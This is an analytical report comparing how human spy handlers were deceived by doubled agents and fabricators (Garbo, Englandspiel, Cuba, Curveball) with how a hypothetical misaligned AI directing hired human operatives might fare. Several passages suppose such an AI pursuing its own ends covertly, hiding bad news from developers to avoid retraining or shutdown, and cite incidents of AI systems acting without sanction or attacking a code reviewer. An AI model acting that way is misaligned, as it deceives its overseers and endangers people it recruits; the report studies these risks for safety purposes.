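# Would an AI directing human operatives be less easily deceived by them than a human handler?

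## The question and the terms it needs

In espionage, a handler is the intelligence officer who directs an agent (the person who supplies the secrets) and judges the agent's reports. Handlers have often kept trusting agents who were working for the other side or inventing their reports, sometimes for years. The usual explanations put much of the blame on the handlers, because their careers depended on a prized agent, they had already spent money and effort on the case, and they hoped it was genuine.

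AI systems can now hire people too, for example through RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026 and lets them post paid tasks. Some researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and such a system might get people to act for it. In this report, an AI sponsor is an AI system that directs people from a distance for its own ends, and an operative is a person who carries out its tasks. ("Agent" refers only to human spies here, although the software industry also uses the word for AI systems that act on their own.) The question is whether operatives would find an AI sponsor harder to deceive than a human handler, because it has no career to protect, or easier, because it cannot check things in person.

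### Doubled agents and fabricators

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) divides the work of a case officer, the American term for a handler, into spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling agents. A handler's control over an agent is often incomplete. In *Observations on the Double Agent*, a once-secret American essay that the CIA released in 1994, Begoum defines control as the capacity to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour by physical or psychological leverage, and adds that most cases fall in grey areas. The handler is also the first person to decide whether an agent's report is true, which is the part of the job at issue here.

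A doubled agent appears to serve one side while working under the other side's control. A fabricator invents reports, usually for money or status. Begoum does not count fabricators as double agents, because they work for themselves. In practice the categories overlap. Mulligan lists being doubled as one reason agents fabricate, along with losing access, fearing dismissal and wanting more pay.

The difference matters because it affects how each kind of deceiver can be detected. A fabricator often has no access to the truth, so comparing his reports with events can expose him. A doubled agent has an intelligence service behind him, and much of what he passes on may be accurate. Begoum describes how a service first sends "build-up" material to raise the agent's standing, so that later deception is better received. Such an agent is a controlled channel, a line of reporting whose content the opponent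 decides. An accurate report is therefore decent evidence against fabrication but rather poor evidence against doubling.

### Why a distant sponsor depends on reports

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI system that hires people gains the use of their five senses. It could ask a courier whether some food smells bad before delivering it, but it would receive only the courier's statement about the smell.

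Philosophers call knowledge of this kind testimony. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services get knowledge from human sources, a single uncorroborated source can only transmit information, so what the receiver gets can't be more reliable than the source and the channel together. Each link lowers the reliability. If one person passes on a message with reliability 0.5 and the next relays it with reliability 0.9, the message the receiver gets has reliability 0.45.

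Independent sources can together exceed the ceiling. In the essay's example, two people who have never been in contact each guess a seven-digit number and name the same one. Each guess alone is nearly worthless, but the chance that they match by coincidence is one in ten million. The reasoning fails if the two have a common source or one opponent supplies both answers, so an AI sponsor gains little from having many operatives unless it can establish that they are independent.

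A small incident shows the dependence in practice. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka insanları kiralayıp çalıştırdı! İşçiler kabusu yaşadı* retells how Reece Rogers, a Wired journalist, accepted a RentAHuman task to deliver flowers and then decided not to do it. The next day he found ten messages from the automated employer, sent at half-hour intervals, asking whether the flowers had arrived. The job turned out to be a marketing stunt for an AI start-up, so it is weak evidence, but the software did respond to Rogers's silence by asking him again.

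Human handlers have also worked at a distance. German officers, for example, ran agents in wartime Britain by letter and radio. But a human handler can usually hope to meet an agent, or send a colleague. An AI sponsor has only electronic messages and whatever other records it can reach, and Mulligan argues that people should now trust electronic messages less by default. Fabricators once needed an intelligence service's help to produce convincing photographs and documents, but Mulligan notes that widely available AI tools now let any fabricator make them.

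### Six claims

The question breaks into six claims, which can be true or false separately. The first three concern biases that an AI sponsor might lack:

1. It has no career stakes. A handler's reputation rises with a valued agent and suffers when the agent proves false, while an AI system has no promotion or pension to lose.
2. It does not count sunk costs. People often continue with a failing course because of what they have already put into it, a pattern that psychologists call escalation of commitment. An AI sponsor might look only at what lies ahead.
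3. It is free of wishful thinking, which means holding a belief more firmly than the evidence allows because one wants it to be true.

The other three concern weaknesses that it might acquire:

4. It has no ground truth, that is, no knowledge of what actually happened apart from the reports about it.
5. Its information environment can be shaped. Authorities who know about the sponsor could influence the news, records and messages that it reads, as well as the reports of any operative they have turned.
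6. It needs to believe in success. A system without a body may have no other means of acting in the physical world, so the conclusion that its operatives have failed or changed sides would leave it with no plan.

In the sixth claim, the system has a "belief" if it acts on an estimate and something other than evidence pushes that estimate upwards, whether or not the system feels anything.

The third and sixth claims are in tension. If depending on operatives leads a sponsor to overestimate their loyalty, the result is a form of wishful thinking, and an AI's lack of human hopes would give it little protection. The fourth and fifth claims don't involve motive, so they would apply even to a perfectly impartial reasoner. The answer therefore depends largely on why human handlers were deceived. Removing their motives should help a great deal if those motives were the main cause. But if the main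 cause was the opponent's control of the evidence, an AI sponsor with a narrower view of the world could do worse than human handlers did.

### The rule for changing one's mind

To separate bias from bad luck one needs a standard for how far a piece of evidence ought to move a belief. Bayes' theorem supplies it. The most convenient form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

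posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the agent is doubled before the new evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the agent is doubled than if the agent is loyal. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which Zlotnick writes as R = P × L in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of trials he took part in as a CIA analyst.

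Suppose a handler thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is doubled. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The handler then sees a warning sign that is ten times more likely to come from a doubled agent than from a loyal one. The new odds are 0.25 × 10, or 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%.

A handler who explains the sign away treats it as equally likely from either sort of agent. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 0.25 and the suspicion stays at 20%. A handler who only partly discounts the sign, giving it a likelihood ratio of three instead of ten, would raise the suspicion to 43% and could still regard the agent as probably loyal. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* reaches the same figure in a medical example, with the same starting odds of 1 to 4 and a test result three times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones.

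In the CIA trials, analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, while a machine stored the running odds and did the multiplication. Zlotnick thought this spared analysts' egos, since they no longer had to defend positions they had already put on record. This is an early form of the hope that a machine might escape a handler's biases. He acknowledged that the arithmetic protects against errors in combining the evidence, but not against misjudging individual items.

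### Where bias can enter

Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, in *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, use Bayes' theorem both to prescribe how people should reason and to describe how they depart from it. A handler or an AI sponsor can depart from it at four places.

The starting suspicion is one. With the same warning sign, a handler who began at 2% instead of 20% would end at about 17%, even if he updated correctly. Whether 2% was reasonable depends on how often agents in that position turn out to be doubled, which few handlers can know. *From Unreliable Sources* traces some intelligence failures to analysts who believed trusted sources about implausible things, such as Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories, without asking how probable those things were before the sources reported them.

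The search for evidence also matters, because a sign that nobody looks for cannot change the odds. Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or weighing evidence so as to favour what one already believes, leads a handler to ask questions that a loyal agent would answer well, even when a doubled agent would answer them equally well. Such answers have a likelihood ratio near 1, so a handler can collect many of them without learning whether the agent is loyal. Begoum was willing to accept otherwise unpromising cases if the service could get an independent view of both the agent and the case. The lack of ground truth would hurt an AI sponsor most here, because the AI may know exactly what to check but have nobody independent to send.

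The weight given to the evidence is the most dangerous of the four, because explaining a sign away can look like careful thought. In Zlotnick's example, a great power masses troops on a small neighbour's border, but by then the analyst has come to think that the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion. Troop movements fit that alternative almost as well, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the strongest warning barely changes the analyst's estimate of the chance of invasion.

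The same thing happens when a handler decides that a suspect agent is loyal but careless. Suppose that half of doubled agents would show the warning sign, that one loyal agent in ten is careless, and that half of careless loyal agents would show the sign while careful ones never would. Then 5% of all loyal agents would show it, and the likelihood ratio is 50 to 5, or ten. A handler who sees the sign and assumes the agent is careless compares 50 with 50 and gets a ratio of one. That ratio would be fair if he had good independent grounds for thinking the agent careless. Without them, he is wrong to infer carelessness from the sign and then ignore the fact that only a tenth of loyal agents are careless.

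Zlotnick adds that an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy tends to depend on what the analyst already thinks of the hypothesis. Sceptics about Soviet missiles in Cuba found it hard to believe refugees who said they had seen objects like missiles. This bias can arise without a career or pension to protect, so an AI sponsor could make the same mistake just by starting out confident. Authorities who shape what it reads could also supply the innocent explanation.

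The last step is the decision to act, which can go wrong even when the belief is right. If keeping a doubled agent and dropping a loyal one each do one unit of harm, a handler who puts the probability that his agent is doubled at 71% expects 0.71 units of harm from keeping him and 0.29 from dropping him. But if the embarrassment of closing the case adds half a unit, the expected harm of dropping him rises to 0.79, and the handler keeps a man he believes is probably doubled. Career stakes and sunk costs can thus distort the decision without distorting the estimate. For an AI sponsor, losing its only means of acting could have the same effect as the handler's embarrassment.

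### What evidence exists

No published study appears to address the question directly. Krook's subject is the closest. He describes the hiring of people by AI systems as under-researched, but his three scenarios concern who is legally responsible for a crime that such a system arranges. Mulligan treats AI as an aid to human officers or as a first contact for volunteers, not as a sponsor with its own goals.

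As of October 2026, no clandestine network run by an AI system has come to light. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks on RentAHuman and classed misaligned autonomous systems as only "partially observed", because they could not rule out that a human operator was behind the suggestive cases. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviewed a range of AI systems and found none with a general procedure for recruiting, paying and verifying human work across institutions. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes incidents from 2026, including an OpenAI system's entry into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, but these are break-ins and other unsanctioned acts by software.

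The arguments on either side therefore draw on three kinds of indirect evidence: the history of deceived handlers, experiments on how language models treat lies and failing plans, and trials in which AI systems managed people in ordinary work. The history needs particular care because historians can often work out what a deceived handler wanted to hear, whereas the corresponding pressure on an AI sponsor may be much harder to identify. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, warns that the methods of threat intelligence assume opponents whose goals are easy to discern. Its example is an AI system that was told to get its code accepted and tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who had rejected the code. The same difficulty could hamper the deceivers, since Begoum holds that feeding material to a hostile service takes a great deal of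 knowledge about that service.

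## How human handlers came to trust agents who were deceiving them

Career stakes, past investment, hope and a lack of independent evidence can each lead a handler to misplace trust, and these four causes are hard to separate afterwards. Handlers seldom write down that they want an agent to be genuine, so historians tend to infer the motive from the mistake, and they can find ambition or hope behind almost any mistake. A letter from the time, or an officer's testimony about his own office, is much better evidence. The four cases below differ a good deal in how much such evidence there is.

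### Garbo and the Double-Cross system

During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, made captured German spies keep reporting to Germany under its control, and invented many more. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford don, chaired the committee that approved their messages. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, a report he wrote for MI5 in 1945, Masterman (1972) claimed that the British "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in Britain for most of the war. An insider's claim of success deserves some suspicion, but Norman Holmes Pearson, who had worked in counter-espionage alongside the British and wrote the book's foreword, says that the German intelligence records the Allies examined after the war gave no reason to doubt it.

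Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, claimed to run the largest of these networks. He reported by letter and later by radio to the Madrid branch of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, and said he had sub-agents in many parts of Britain, all of them imaginary.

Pujol's German correspondents were hard to please at first. In September 1941, before MI5 took over his correspondence, his handler in Madrid called his latest letters "of little use", told him to leave out personal observations and said the Abwehr had no interest in third-hand information. In 1942, when he passed on overheard remarks about Allied bombing plans, the Abwehr insisted on verified information. That August it also told him to write less.

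These are the complaints of a competent handler. He wanted dates, units and places, which was a sensible way to screen out a lone fabricator but worked poorly against MI5, whose writers could supply as much detail as the Abwehr liked. In October 1942, for example, Pujol reported ten heavy tanks and four light ones near the Scottish village of Fenwick, and described the troops' shoulder badges. The Abwehr had nobody independent to send to check the report.

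MI5 also worked on Pujol's relationship with the Abwehr. In August 1942 it had him complain that his secret ink was easy to detect, that he was short of money and that his nerves were suffering. The Abwehr answered in October with £500 and a promise of £1,000 to £2,000 more, a much larger commitment than it had made before. The following June, Pujol proposed to sabotage a huge arms depot in caves at Chislehurst, in Kent, and invited Friedrich Knappe, one of the Madrid officers, to come over and supervise. The depot, like his agents, was invented. The British knew from intercepted messages that Madrid sent Berlin a detailed report on the depot but withheld the sabotage plan and the invitation.

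Karl Kühlenthal, the head of the Madrid branch, eventually explained his refusal in February 1944. He wrote that going ahead would mean abandoning "all the immense work and the network which you have organized". This is the closest anyone in the case came to writing that past investment mattered, but it is ambiguous. His words may show a reluctance to waste past work. But he also believed the network was real, so it was reasonable for him to protect it for what it could still report.

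Kühlenthal's handling of warnings is harder to excuse. Early in 1944 Pujol told him that a courier had blackmailed the network for £2,000, and that an unknown German officer had sold its Lisbon cover address to the British embassy. If the British had the address, they might well have taken control of the network. Kühlenthal replied that he found everything so perfect that he had practically nothing to add. MI5 had invented both betrayals, so the warning came with an innocent explanation and the indignation expected of a loyal agent.

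Kühlenthal was just as forgiving of a sub-agent who had supposedly moved to Canada and whose letters in secret ink the Germans often could not read. In April 1944 he wrote that he could not yet judge the man's work because so many letters had failed to develop, but that the legible parts proved the man knew very well what was of interest. He asked Pujol not to mention the failures to the sub-agent, apparently because he worried more about the man's morale than about whether he was any good.

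By this time Madrid had been sending the network's observations to Berlin for months without adding any assessment. On 7 June 1944, the day after the Normandy landings, Kühlenthal told Pujol that his work had left the German command "completely forewarned and prepared". In fact the network had helped persuade the command that about 150,000 men were waiting to attack near Calais, though no such force existed. The attack had not come by late August, yet Kühlenthal was still passing on headquarters' thanks and congratulating Pujol on his Iron Cross. Similarly, when the Allies landed in Sicily in 1943 instead of where planted documents had indicated, the Germans went on believing the documents and concluded that the Allies had changed their plans.

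By then Kühlenthal's own standing owed a great deal to Pujol, because he shared in the praise for Pujol's reports. There is direct evidence that careers mattered in the Abwehr as a whole. American analysts who studied captured documents and interrogations after the war found that its officers could enjoy their postings as long as they sent in enough reports, and one officer had told his interrogators that an agent under enemy control was better than no agent at all. Kühlenthal's personal ambition and hope are inferred from the tone of his letters, though the inferences are fairly safe.

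The Germans had little independent evidence against which to check their agents' reports. The historian Michael Howard attributed the success of British deception to codebreaking and good security at home. Security kept out other German sources, and codebreaking let MI5 see which of its stories the Germans believed. Even the scraps of true information that MI5 let its double agents send, often taken from newspapers, were among the best intelligence the Abwehr had about Britain.

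### Englandspiel

While MI5 was doing this to the Abwehr, the Abwehr was doing much the same to the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that sent saboteurs into occupied Europe. The Germans called their operation Englandspiel, the England Game. According to The Independent, they captured Hubert Lauwers, an SOE wireless operator in the Netherlands, in early March 1942 and forced him to transmit to London. Lauwers was confident that London would notice his false security check, a prearranged signal that showed whether an operator was free. SOE missed the warning and told him to receive another agent, whom the Germans captured after he landed on 27 March.

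SOE kept accepting messages without proper security checks. It even told one operator by radio that he should use his check, which revealed to the Germans that such checks existed. TracesOfWar's *England game* dates the affair from March 1942 to May 1943 and reports that the Germans captured dozens of agents on landing.

SOE's Dutch section in London believed it had 62 underground networks, with around 420 Dutch civilians in training, according to Malcher's *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* (2021). This is a popular account, and its exact figures need caution. Heroespath, a history newsletter, reports that the Germans killed 47 SOE and resistance prisoners at Mauthausen in September 1944, a figure that also needs caution.

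The reprimand about security checks makes sense only if London believed the operator was free and had been careless, which suggests how it explained the warnings away. The newsletter's explanation for this does not depend on stupidity or ambition. Messages reached London after two wireless hops and at least one round of enciphering and deciphering, and errors were normal, so a missing check could look like an ordinary error.

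That defence could excuse a mistake in the first week, but noise could hardly explain one that lasted for fourteen months. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that garbling or haste removes the check from a third of a free operator's messages, while a captured operator leaves it out nine times in ten. A missing check is then 2.7 times as likely from a captured operator as from a free one. If London initially put the chance that the operator was in German hands at 5%, one missing check would raise it only to about 12%, and carrying on might be reasonable. Three missing checks in a row should raise it to about 51%, and five to about 88%.

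The calculation assumes that each omission is independent of the others. If a loyal operator had a habit of forgetting his check, London would learn little more from his fifth omission than from his first. SOE seems to have assumed such a habit, and the reprimand could not show whether it was right, because a captured operator could correct the fault as easily as a free one.

In one often-told episode, a British operator tested whether a German was running a station in the Netherlands by ending a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", the usual German sign-off. The station answered "HH" at once, as a German operator would from habit, whereas a British agent would have been puzzled.

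The reasons SOE's officers settled on carelessness as the explanation come mostly from later historians. A Spectator review (2002) of M. R. D. Foot's official history describes increasing pressure for results on people ill-equipped to produce them, while senior officers focused mostly on other countries. The economist Hugh van der Mandele adds that until March 1943 SOE had only two other notable successes, its secret armies in France and its sabotage of a heavy-water plant in Norway. SOE therefore had reason to want its Dutch networks to be real, though this did not necessarily govern how an officer read a particular message.

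Another plausible guess is that SOE's officers kept trusting the network because they had already invested so much in it. Each agent they dropped would have made the truth more painful, because admitting that the Germans controlled the network meant admitting that SOE had delivered that agent to the enemy. Van der Mandele thinks psychologists would speak of "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a favoured line of thought. That term could describe the effect of hope or past investment equally well.

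He also cites Foot to show that other SOE sections missed signs that the Germans had taken over their radio sets. This counts against explanations based on the ambitions of the Dutch section's officers. If sections with different chiefs and networks made the same mistake, the fault probably lay at least partly in how SOE judged messages. An article on TracesOfWar still raises the possibility that the British were running a deception of their own. If they were, Englandspiel would not be a case of misplaced trust, but misplaced trust is the simpler explanation and fits the known blunders well enough.

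### The CIA's Cuban agents

In June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, drove from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and surrendered to American diplomats. According to *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, by the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta, he said that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion had been working for Fidel Castro. The columnists' CIA sources said he gave enough names and dates to convince them, and that false information from these agents had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

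The number of agents is less certain. Coffey's (2012) review of *Castro's Secrets*, a book by Brian Latell, a former US national intelligence officer for Latin America, gives a figure of more than four dozen. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* gives some four dozen over 40 years, but Castro had been in power for only 28 years when Aspillaga defected. It also reports that Cuban television exposed 27 of them. A *Miami Herald* report that the CIA filed with Anderson and Van Atta's columns mentions at least 55, but that figure counts operations in which Aspillaga said he had taken part. None of these figures is an official CIA total.

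Aspillaga's word alone would be weak evidence. In the same *Herald* report, a former American counter-intelligence expert said Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer and warned that he might be misleading the United States. But the Cuban government, which had reason to dislike him, soon made similar claims. In July 1987 it broadcast films of American diplomats apparently collecting bags and leaving equipment in the woods outside Havana. According to Time magazine, it did so then because Aspillaga was talking to the CIA and the agents' cover was already blown. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, later acknowledged that double agents in Cuba had duped the agency.

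According to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*, ten self-declared double agents then told reporters that they had met CIA contacts in Spain, Panama, India and Japan. They displayed radios that they said the CIA had given them, and one claimed to have received a CIA commendation medal at the suggestion of William Casey, then the agency's director. The ten were taking part in a propaganda campaign, and they gave inconsistent reasons for going public. But if their accounts are even roughly right, the CIA's officers had plenty of chances to assess their agents in person and were still deceived.

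Part of the reason may be that Cuba chose many of the agents. All ten said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. Coffey quotes a Cuban defector who recalled that when his service learned a CIA officer was interested in a Latin American in a third country, it would get to that person first. Coffey also reports another defector's estimate that 95% of Cuba's agents worked unpaid, out of conviction. One of the ten told reporters that the CIA thinks everyone has a price. If he was right, a recruit who took the CIA's money would have reassured his handler because his motive seemed clear, although a double agent would take the money just as readily.

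The CIA could not have learned much by comparing these agents with each other if one service controlled nearly all of them. An opponent who controls only a few agents has to worry that an honest one will contradict them.

Neither Coffey nor Anderson and Van Atta describe a specific warning that the CIA received before 1987 and explained away, which would be the most useful evidence for diagnosing bias. The charge that CIA officers put their careers first comes from Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the agency. In an article that the Free Beacon summarises, he blamed bureaucratic culture and careerism for a failure that also extended to East Germany and the Soviet Union. Fischer knew the agency from inside, but he had sued it in 1996 over what he saw as mistreatment for criticising it, and his charge is a broad judgement about an institution.

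His most damaging example is Soviet. He says the CIA kept handling agents it knew to be fraudulent while the division in charge covered up the loss of its genuine ones. If so, those officers were no longer deceived, and their failure was in what they decided to do.

Latell's own, simpler explanation is that until Aspillaga's defection "we grossly underestimated the Cubans" (MercoPress, 2012). A handler who underrates the opposing service starts with too little suspicion of each agent, even if neither ambition nor hope influences him. From the 1970s, some CIA officers also dismissed questions about the loyalty of colleagues and agents as "sickthink". Their reaction is easier to understand given the agency's long imprisonment of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector it later accepted as genuine.

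### Curveball

The case of "Curveball" is far better documented. This was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer whom German intelligence questioned from early 2000, and who said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans passed his information to the human-intelligence service of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports from him by September 2001 without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. Its officials said afterwards that their job was only to pass the information on, and that the analysts who read the reports were responsible for checking the source.

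In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies jointly stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. Curveball's fabricated reports were instrumental in the change. In 2005 a presidential commission judged that reliance on him was the "primary reason" the agencies misjudged Iraq's biological weapons so badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

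Warnings began almost at once. In May 2000 an American official on loan to the CIA met Curveball and noticed he was badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators but was still inclined to believe a significant part of his story. That autumn a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and added that, to avoid embarrassment, his service would deny having said so.

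CIA analysts knew of several of these concerns but treated them more as signs of instability than of dishonesty. They believed Curveball because his reports were detailed and technically plausible, and because other sources seemed to agree. Detail had impressed the Abwehr too. But Curveball was an engineer, so he could describe machinery in detail whether or not his reports were true.

Physical evidence also contradicted him. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route his mobile plants supposedly used. Analysts set the images aside because they did not fit the rest of his story, or speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool American intelligence. When years of searches by United Nations inspectors found no mobile plants, the CIA wrote in a memorandum that this meant the plants were well hidden.

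This reasoning violates Bayes' theorem. If finding a plant would raise the probability that plants exist, then searching and failing to find one must lower it, at least slightly. Suppose a search had just a 10% chance of finding a hidden plant. One failed search would cut the odds that the plants existed to nine-tenths of what they had been, and twenty independent failures would cut them to about an eighth. The analysts could fairly say that Iraq was good at hiding things, but each failed search would still be evidence against the plants, only weaker.

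The agreement from other sources was largely illusory. The October 2002 estimate cited multiple sources but relied overwhelmingly on one. Three other people had each provided a single report about mobile facilities. One of them recanted in October 2003. Another came through an Iraqi exile group, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's own human-intelligence service had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but it failed to withdraw his report, which ended up in the estimate.

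In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody had checked Curveball properly. She pointed out that his reporting had improved until he received the equivalent of a green card and then declined, and that the supposed corroboration proved only that he had visited the places he described. An analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and backed by another source. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, whom he considered the expert on the case. Two months later Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations.

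Curveball's German handlers had a lower opinion of him. They told the Los Angeles Times that his information was often vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm. They said this after the invasion, when it suited them, and their service had officially stood by him beforehand. But the German official's private warning came in 2002, before the war. On the whole, the people who had met Curveball doubted him more than the analysts who had only read his reports, so his case is better evidence for the value of personal contact than the Cuban case is.

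Concern for careers played a part in how slowly the CIA gave up Curveball's story. By October 2003 some CIA analysts in Iraq had concluded that it was "all false". In January 2004 travel records confirmed that he had been abroad when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons plant. CIA managers still hesitated, and analysts said this was because of how an admission would look to the agency's leaders and to policymakers. The CIA's inspector general gave less embarrassing reasons, including that managers were waiting for investigators to finish and for a chance to question Curveball. Neither account shows that career worries led anyone to believe him in the first place.

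The commission thought that analysts were "unduly wedded" to a source who supported their assumptions. This resembles past investment, but the analysts had invested more in a theory about Iraq than in Curveball himself. Fear explains their trust better than hope does. They had underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because of Iraqi deception, and were afraid of missing the weapons again. The lesson was reasonable in 1991, but by 2002 it had made them too willing to read an absence of evidence as concealment.

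The CIA did not get to question Curveball until March 2004. When its interviewers asked him about the wall, he could not explain it. In May the CIA formally declared his reporting a fabrication.

### The four cases compared by cause

| Cause | Garbo | Englandspiel | CIA's Cuban agents | Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career stakes | Direct evidence for the Abwehr in general; inference for Kühlenthal | Foot describes pressure for results; its effect on judgement is inference | A broad charge by Fischer | Analysts' testimony about the slow retreat, but not about the original belief |
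| Past investment | One ambiguous letter from Kühlenthal | Inference | No direct evidence | The commission's judgement that analysts were wedded to a theory |
| Hope | Inference from Kühlenthal's letters | Inference, under the name of tunnel vision | No direct evidence | Poor fit: analysts feared another underestimate |
| Lack of independent evidence | Direct evidence | Only partial, since the messages contained warnings | Probable, if nearly every source was doubled | Direct evidence of no access, but satellite images contradicted him |
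| Other causes | MI5 could read the Abwehr's messages | Routine transmission errors | Low opinion of Cuban intelligence | Overcorrection after 1991 |

Lack of independent evidence is the only one of the four causes with good support in most of the cases, but it may not be the main one, because handlers who catch their doubled agents usually start with poor evidence too. The four cases are also famous because the deception worked for so long, and they include no comparison group of equally ambitious handlers who noticed in time. They can therefore show how handlers came to trust deceptive agents, but not how often each cause leads to that mistake.

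SOE received messages without proper security checks, and the American analysts had the satellite images, but both gave this evidence too little weight. A lack of evidence therefore cannot fully explain why they were deceived. Kühlenthal's case was different because his opponent wrote most of the warnings he received. Whether the CIA also overlooked warnings about its Cuban agents remains unclear because no one has shown what it knew before 1987.

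Most of the direct evidence about careers concerns what officers did once they trusted or doubted an agent. Abwehr officers kept sending reports because reports kept them in their posts, and CIA managers were slow to disown Curveball even after some of their own analysts had. A handler with no career to protect would probably have stopped relying on these agents sooner. It is less clear that he would have avoided being deceived in the first place, because several of the worst errors needed no personal motive. SOE took repeated omissions for carelessness, American analysts counted a known fabricator's reports as corroboration, and the CIA thought too little of the Cubans' abilities to suspect them.

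## The view that an AI sponsor would lack the motives that misled human handlers

An AI sponsor might be hard to deceive because a system with no wish for promotion, vindication or good news should read the same reports more coldly than a human handler. This argument does not require the AI to be cleverer than Kühlenthal or better informed than SOE, only to give each warning its proper weight. Whether lacking those motives would have this effect depends on what causes each bias in people, which psychologists have found surprisingly hard to establish.

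### Career stakes

A handler's career depends on how other people rate his judgement, and experiments suggest that people often wrongly reward sticking with an earlier investment. Umphres (2020), a doctoral dissertation, reports four experiments and a replication in which 2,754 American adults judged other people's decisions. They rated those who continued after an investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without a prior investment the ratings reversed, so they were rewarding loyalty to the investment rather than boldness in general. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, found a similar effect on trust in three experiments with 3,888 people. If intelligence services work the same way, a handler who drops an agent after five years may lose standing even when he is right to do so.

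An AI sponsor has no colleagues or superiors to reward it for persisting. This is the strongest part of the view because it doesn't require guessing what an AI feels.

One objection is that an AI system may also have reason to avoid looking like a failure, because its developers may be able to retrain it, replace it or shut it down, and it may need to keep running to reach its goal. That would give it a reason to hide bad news from its developers, but not necessarily from itself. The threat could even make it more suspicious of its operatives, since one secretly working for the authorities might lead them to it. Its judgement is at greater risk if it reasons in writing that its overseers can read. It could not then easily keep a private estimate separate from the one it shows them, and the pressure to look successful might affect the reasoning itself.

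### Sunk costs

The classic explanation of escalation is self-justification. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play a financial officer dividing money between two divisions of a company. Some chose where the first sum went, while others inherited an earlier officer's choice. The students committed more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves, and Staw concluded that they were trying to make the earlier decision look reasonable. Later researchers added that people carry on partly to avoid regret.

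An AI sponsor with no self-image to defend would seem safe from both, but the evidence for these drivers in people is weaker than their fame suggests. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated Staw's exercise with 400 people. Those who had chosen a failing division gave it $8.4 million of a new $20 million, while those who had inherited it gave $7.0 million, so responsibility made some difference. But people whose choice had succeeded gave $11.5 million, so on the whole failure led people to invest less. A second experiment, on regret and personal responsibility, did not replicate. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), an earlier attempt to repeat Staw's result with 365 people, also found no escalation. Its participants put more money into the more promising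 projects.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, put the sunk cost effect down to a wish not to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have paid to finish the project. When the company had spent nothing on such a plane and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build one, only 10 of 60 agreed.

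The investment affected belief as well as action. Students who read that the company had already spent the money estimated the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among the other students. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or people raised it because they meant to continue. Either would be bad for a handler, who is supposed to estimate his agent's loyalty before deciding what to do about it.

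Another of their experiments counts against the view that removing the motive removes the bias. It described the airline in the third person, so the readers had not made the investment themselves and would not be embarrassed by it. The effect shrank, but 37 of 58 still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 2 of 37 who would have started it. The readers may have been misapplying the rule of thumb that one should not waste what has already been paid for.

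Arkes and Blumer also discuss the economist Richard Thaler's explanation, which doesn't involve pride. It uses prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. A man who has paid $12 for a football ticket minds a blizzard on the way to the game less than a friend who got his ticket free, because for him the discomfort comes on top of a loss he already feels. An AI system would be influenced in this way only if its training had given it a similar way of valuing losses.

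A language model could pick up a rule of thumb more easily, because people write it down. Arkes and Blumer begin with two American senators who argued in 1981 that stopping a half-built waterway would waste the money already spent on it. A language model learns by predicting text that people have written, including many arguments like this, so it could learn to make them in the right circumstances without having any money, pride or voters of its own. Training on human approval might add to the problem. If people prefer decision makers who persist, as Umphres found, a model trained on those people's ratings of its advice could learn to persist.

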